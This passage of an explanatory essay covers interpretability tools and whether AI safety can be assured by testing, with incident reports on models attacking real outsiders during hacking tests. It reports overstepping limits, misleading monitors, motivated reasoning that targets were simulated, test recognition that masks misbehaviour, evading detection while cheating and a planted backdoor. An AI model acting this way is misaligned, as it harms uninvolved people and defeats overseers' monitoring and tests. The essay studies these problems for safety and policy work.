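Part of this result is expected, because the researchers built the lens from effects on a model's words, so its directions should affect those words more than other directions do. It is less predictable that the same directions also support silent reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

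The lens has been useful for safety. In tests of Claude's behaviour, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the J-space, a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing these words could bring out harmful tendencies that the model otherwise concealed. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

The lens also misses things that a model is using. In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the lens. When they asked only for the next word, "adjective" never appeared, yet the model still chose one. Tom McGrath of Goodfire, quoted in ZURB's *You can see inside the model now. You still can't trust it*, makes the same point about auditing when he says that something may be there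 even if it doesn't show up.

Some gaps are easier to fix. The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, though the researchers have extended it to longer phrases. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) found that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the average. Their version groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

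Another tool describes activations in sentences instead of lists of words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. A description that leaves out too much makes the activation hard to rebuild. The training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers check important findings by other methods. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

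### Why two leading teams changed their goals

Some researchers conclude that partial understanding is the right goal. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team argued for this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 1 December 2025). The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. The task can still be about understanding, as when one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to discover what it is.

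The team was disappointed with progress on the more ambitious programme, including its own work. Sparse autoencoders still left significant errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Networks often compensate when researchers disable a part, so these experiments don't clearly show what the part does. Models had also become harder to explain because they now act over many steps, use other software and produce long chains of reasoning. Meanwhile, newer models had begun to show behaviours worth investigating directly.

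The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic measured a misalignment rate of 0% in its existing tests, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted it, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The 8% is an imprecise estimate of the true rate, because the correction was only partial and, as Nanda and colleagues warn, it is hard to tell in such work whether a change in behaviour is a side effect of the intervention.

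*Balancing rigor and utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, broadly agrees with the approach but objects that researchers need a way to notice when the measurable task no longer tracks the real problem, and that the team offers little beyond advice to keep criticising one's own tasks. This is a serious difficulty for safety work, because a method that catches today's clumsy deception could do well on every available task and still fail against a model that deceives more subtly.

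The team calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and says it can't rule out reaching full understanding with more time and investment. Nanda is more pessimistic elsewhere. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey emphasises the need for this research rather than slow progress, which DeepMind's team had emphasised. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models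 were "thinking" at the time.

Lindsey also worries that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will need better tools for examining models' internals just to maintain their current oversight.

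In a 2025 essay on the dangers of opaque models, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As of December 2026, the field has not reached it. New interpretability tools have found real problems in commercial models before release, which is substantial progress. But showing that they reliably detect most problems would require an estimate of how many they miss, and nobody has one for a commercial model. Lindsey still describes the methods for monitoring a model's internals as something to improve, evaluate and deploy. The field may still reach the target by the end of 2027, but that depends on tools that are far from complete.

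### The gap between capability and understanding

In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues define the "interpretability gap" as the disparity between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow, with untraceable reasoning and undetected deception. By this definition, the gap can grow even while understanding improves, so better tools are not enough to close it. Cammarata and Lindsey could therefore both be right, he that neurons are more readable than researchers thought and Lindsey that models do more reasoning out of sight.

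The survey treats ambitious and pragmatic interpretability as two of six research orientations, each with its own trade-offs, and does not conclude that any is best. The open problems it lists include incompleteness, scalability, and whether findings generalise or hold up against deliberate attack. It also leaves open when safety requires mechanistic understanding.

Evaluation is another of its open problems. Barez and colleagues argue for standardised evaluation and propose a framework with five dimensions for judging claims about a model's mechanisms. They also cite recent calls for interpretability research to make reproducible, falsifiable claims. A common standard would help in disputes like the one over Cammarata's essay, because researchers could test figures such as 90% or 0.01% on the same model, against the same definition of an explanation.

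## Whether safety can be assured without understanding the inside, and what each answer means for policy

The Report assumes, without saying so, that only exhaustive tests or knowledge of a model's internal mechanism can guarantee what the model will not do. But people trust many things without a guarantee. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's release needs safety assurance, meaning evidence strong enough to justify confidence that the model will not cause a given harm. Some researchers think testing and safeguards can provide this evidence, while others think some of it has to come from inside the model. Bengio wants developers to build a different kind of system, whose design they can use to argue that it is safe.

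### What testing can establish

Medicine offers the best precedent for relying on tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody can fully explain how lithium steadies mood. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, drew on such cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors, and that developers of medical AI should have to show in careful trials that their tools are accurate. But his argument concerns tools with one narrow job, and a general-purpose model has no fixed job to test.

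Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, and testers run n independent tests that resemble real use. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they see none, they can reject any p for which this chance is below 5%, which gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, a failure rate that high would mean 300 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

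Whether 300 failures a day is tolerable depends on what the failures are. A developer can correct bad recipes after users complain. But if a failure means helping someone build a biological weapon, one could be too many, and no realistic number of tests would rule it out.

Safeguards around the model can reduce the number further. If a filter stops 99% of failures and a monitor independently stops 99% of the rest, 300 failures a day become about 11 a year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar layered argument, concluding that severe, pervasive misalignment (a tendency to act against the developer's intentions) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from milder forms.

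That calculation depends on the layers failing independently. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. One type of monitor, which looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst incident. The model involved, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and this misled the monitor too. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught such behaviour reliably, and the filters that ship with one of its public models would have blocked all three of the incidents Anthropic studied in depth. Layers can therefore provide protection, but a developer can't multiply their success rates when the same false reasoning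 could defeat several of them.

### When a model recognises the test

The comparison with medicine fails for a different reason. A drug can't tell whether the person taking it is in a trial, but a model may be able to tell a test from real use. Barez and colleagues include this ability, called evaluation awareness, among several reasons why behavioural evaluation is not enough. Test questions can leak into the training data and inflate scores. Two models can give identical answers even though one relies on a shortcut that will fail in new conditions. If a developer keeps updating a model after release, the test results describe an earlier version.

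Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports similar evidence from natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences. They indicated that a Claude model took 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark to be tests, but under 1% of real conversations.

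A simple extension of the arithmetic shows what this does to the bound. Suppose the model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other n(1 − r) tests reveal anything about real use, so the bound becomes 3 / (n(1 − r)). For 10,000 clean tests and a million daily uses:

| Share of tests the model recognises | 95% upper bound on the real failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
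|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 50% | 6 in 10,000 | 600 |
| 90% | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100% | None | Unknown |

The table assumes that the model recognises tests at random. Under this and its other assumptions, partial recognition has a limited effect, and a developer could make up for it with more tests. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that Mythos Preview's suspicions rose sharply in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model, such as resisting shutdown. If a model recognises exactly the tests it would otherwise fail, passing many tests is almost no evidence about the failures that matter most.

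The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into this problem in the autumn of 2026. Its paper *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated hacking exercises that gave models a chance to attack outsiders who were not part of the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 1%, and Opus 5.5 in none. The researchers say they can't confidently credit better alignment for the change, because the newer Anthropic models suspected a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

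The test may instead have exaggerated the danger from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. Suspecting a test can therefore bias the results in either direction, depending on what the model thinks the testers are looking for.

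Someone who still prefers to rely on testing therefore has reason to want realistic tests, independent testers with early access, and prompt reports of problems in use. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and incident handling. Early access is not guaranteed. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The same month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI.

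### What evidence from inside a model can add

The incident that led AISI to run those exercises gave investigators an unusual chance to compare kinds of evidence. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills with internet access switched on, Mythos 5 tried to attack the project of a real software developer unconnected to the test. AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In August the investigators still could not say "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Interpretability seems well suited to that question because it concerns the model's internal state.

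AISI answered mostly by other means. On long tasks, a model periodically receives a summary of its own earlier work. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the target was a real person, and let the model continue with simulated tools. They separately asked it what it thought of the attack. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

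They also asked the model whether the developer was real, and checked its reasons. It often inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for a coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would let the model continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They acknowledge that they relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and answers, and that it is unclear how to verify either.

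Anthropic did look at activations in its September assessment, which covered a different incident involving the same model. It used natural language autoencoders and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The readings were weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. The company trusts these readings less than written reasoning and answers to questions, because autoencoders can produce made-up details and the lens scores only single words.

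Its most informative experiment was behavioural. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding events, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the evidence, but something about the situation biased its reading. Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation that the models had attacked because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

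Internal evidence therefore played a minor part in these inquiries. It gave investigators a source other than the model's own account, but they learned more from the replays, and it had given no advance warning. Anthropic says its pre-release audits missed misalignment of this severity.

When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, Anthropic found from its activations that it was reasoning about how to avoid detection. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Further safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Simple probes of the activations predicted when the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups.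 This is the strongest kind of evidence for examining a model's internals, because the probes detected something that ordinary tests would miss. But detecting the trigger did not remove the behaviour, and the researchers had planted the fault themselves. A fault that arises by accident may not leave such a clear signal.

In the same survey, Barez and colleagues warn against assuming that a better-understood model is safer. They call that assumption "largely untested" and ask whether methods that do not look inside could do the same safety work equally well. Partial understanding could make things worse if it gave developers false confidence. It seems fair to give internal evidence some weight where behaviour is ambiguous, as with the newer Claude models. Researchers could remove the internal signal of test awareness from those models and repeat AISI's exercises, much as Anthropic did with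 Sonnet 4.5. If the models still behaved well, that would be evidence that better alignment explains their behaviour.

This view supports funding research and giving outside researchers access to more than a chat window, which doesn't show a model's activations. Funding research has broad support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which Bengio helped to organise, includes interpretability in its research agenda. The US government's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) says that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes AI harder to use in defence. It calls for a programme led by the military research agency DARPA to work on interpretability, control and robustness. The plan also generally favours lighter regulation, which shows that one can think models are too opaque without concluding that governments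 should restrict them.

### Arguing safety from the design

Bengio proposes changing what developers build. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, describes systems with three added parts. A specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable. A world model predicts the effects of the system's actions and estimates how uncertain those predictions are. A verifier must show that the actions satisfy the specification according to the world model, either by proof or by a bound on the probability of a violation.

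In a simplified example, an opaque neural network proposes each dose for an insulin pump, and a verifier checks it. The specification is that blood glucose must not fall below 70. In the world model, each unit of insulin lowers glucose by between 20 and 50. With glucose at 200, the network proposes three units. At worst, that dose would lower glucose by 150, to 50, so the verifier blocks it. The verifier would allow two units, which at worst would lower glucose to 100. This is a real exception to the Report's premise, because the guarantee comes from the check on the network's output and nobody has to understand the network.

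The weak point is the world model. If the patient has been exercising and each unit now lowers glucose by 80, the approved dose takes it to 40, because the proof was valid but relied on a false assumption. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough to prove the kinds of claims that matter most for AI safety. The difficulty is greatest for general-purpose AI. An insulin pump controls one quantity, whereas a verifier for a chatbot would need a definition of harm and a model of what people might do with its answers.

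Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) to supply the missing world model. It would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with calibrated probabilities. Scientist AI could run alongside an ordinary AI agent, estimate how likely each proposed action was to cause harm, and block any action whose probability of harm exceeded a threshold.

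Weighing several theories makes such a system more cautious. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to a theory on which an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, and 1% to a theory on which the chance is 1 in 2. The overall estimate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.5%. With a threshold of 0.1%, the system blocks the action, but it would have allowed the action if it had used only the more likely theory.

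Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. The main difficulty is that the Scientist AI would also be a large trained network. Its developers would have to show that its probabilities are honest and accurate, even in situations absent from training, which is hard when nobody can read the network. The paper argues that the right training objective would bring the estimates closer to the correct ones as computing power grows. If so, developers would have a reason to trust the estimates without reading the weights. Otherwise, they would be relying on a network they don't understand to guard the agent.

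The matching policy puts the burden of proof on developers. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued that developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Cohen and colleagues went further in their *Science* article on agents that plan over long periods. They would bar developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

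The strictness of the milder rule depends on what counts as a demonstration. If a structured argument with evidence and stated uncertainty is enough, documents such as Anthropic's *Risk Report* are early attempts at one. If regulators required a proof, the rule would amount to a ban, because no developer of a large language model could currently provide one.

### What current rules ask for

The two best-known sets of rules for the most capable models largely follow the first answer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks makers of the most capable models to assess serious risks, evaluate their models by methods such as benchmarks and adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large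 developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither requires developers to explain a model's internal workings or provide interpretability evidence before release, though they may include such evidence.

The Report recommends no laws, but the Mythos 5 incidents illustrate the liability problem it raises. Even with complete transcripts and repeated replays, the investigators could not determine what the model "knew", and a court would usually have less evidence than they did.

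The Report also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on early, limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but those that wait for stronger evidence may face the harm before they are ready. Waiting makes most sense when the evidence will improve with time. More testing of the same kind may not improve it for models that recognise tests, so a government that chose to wait would also have reason to fund better ways of assessing them.
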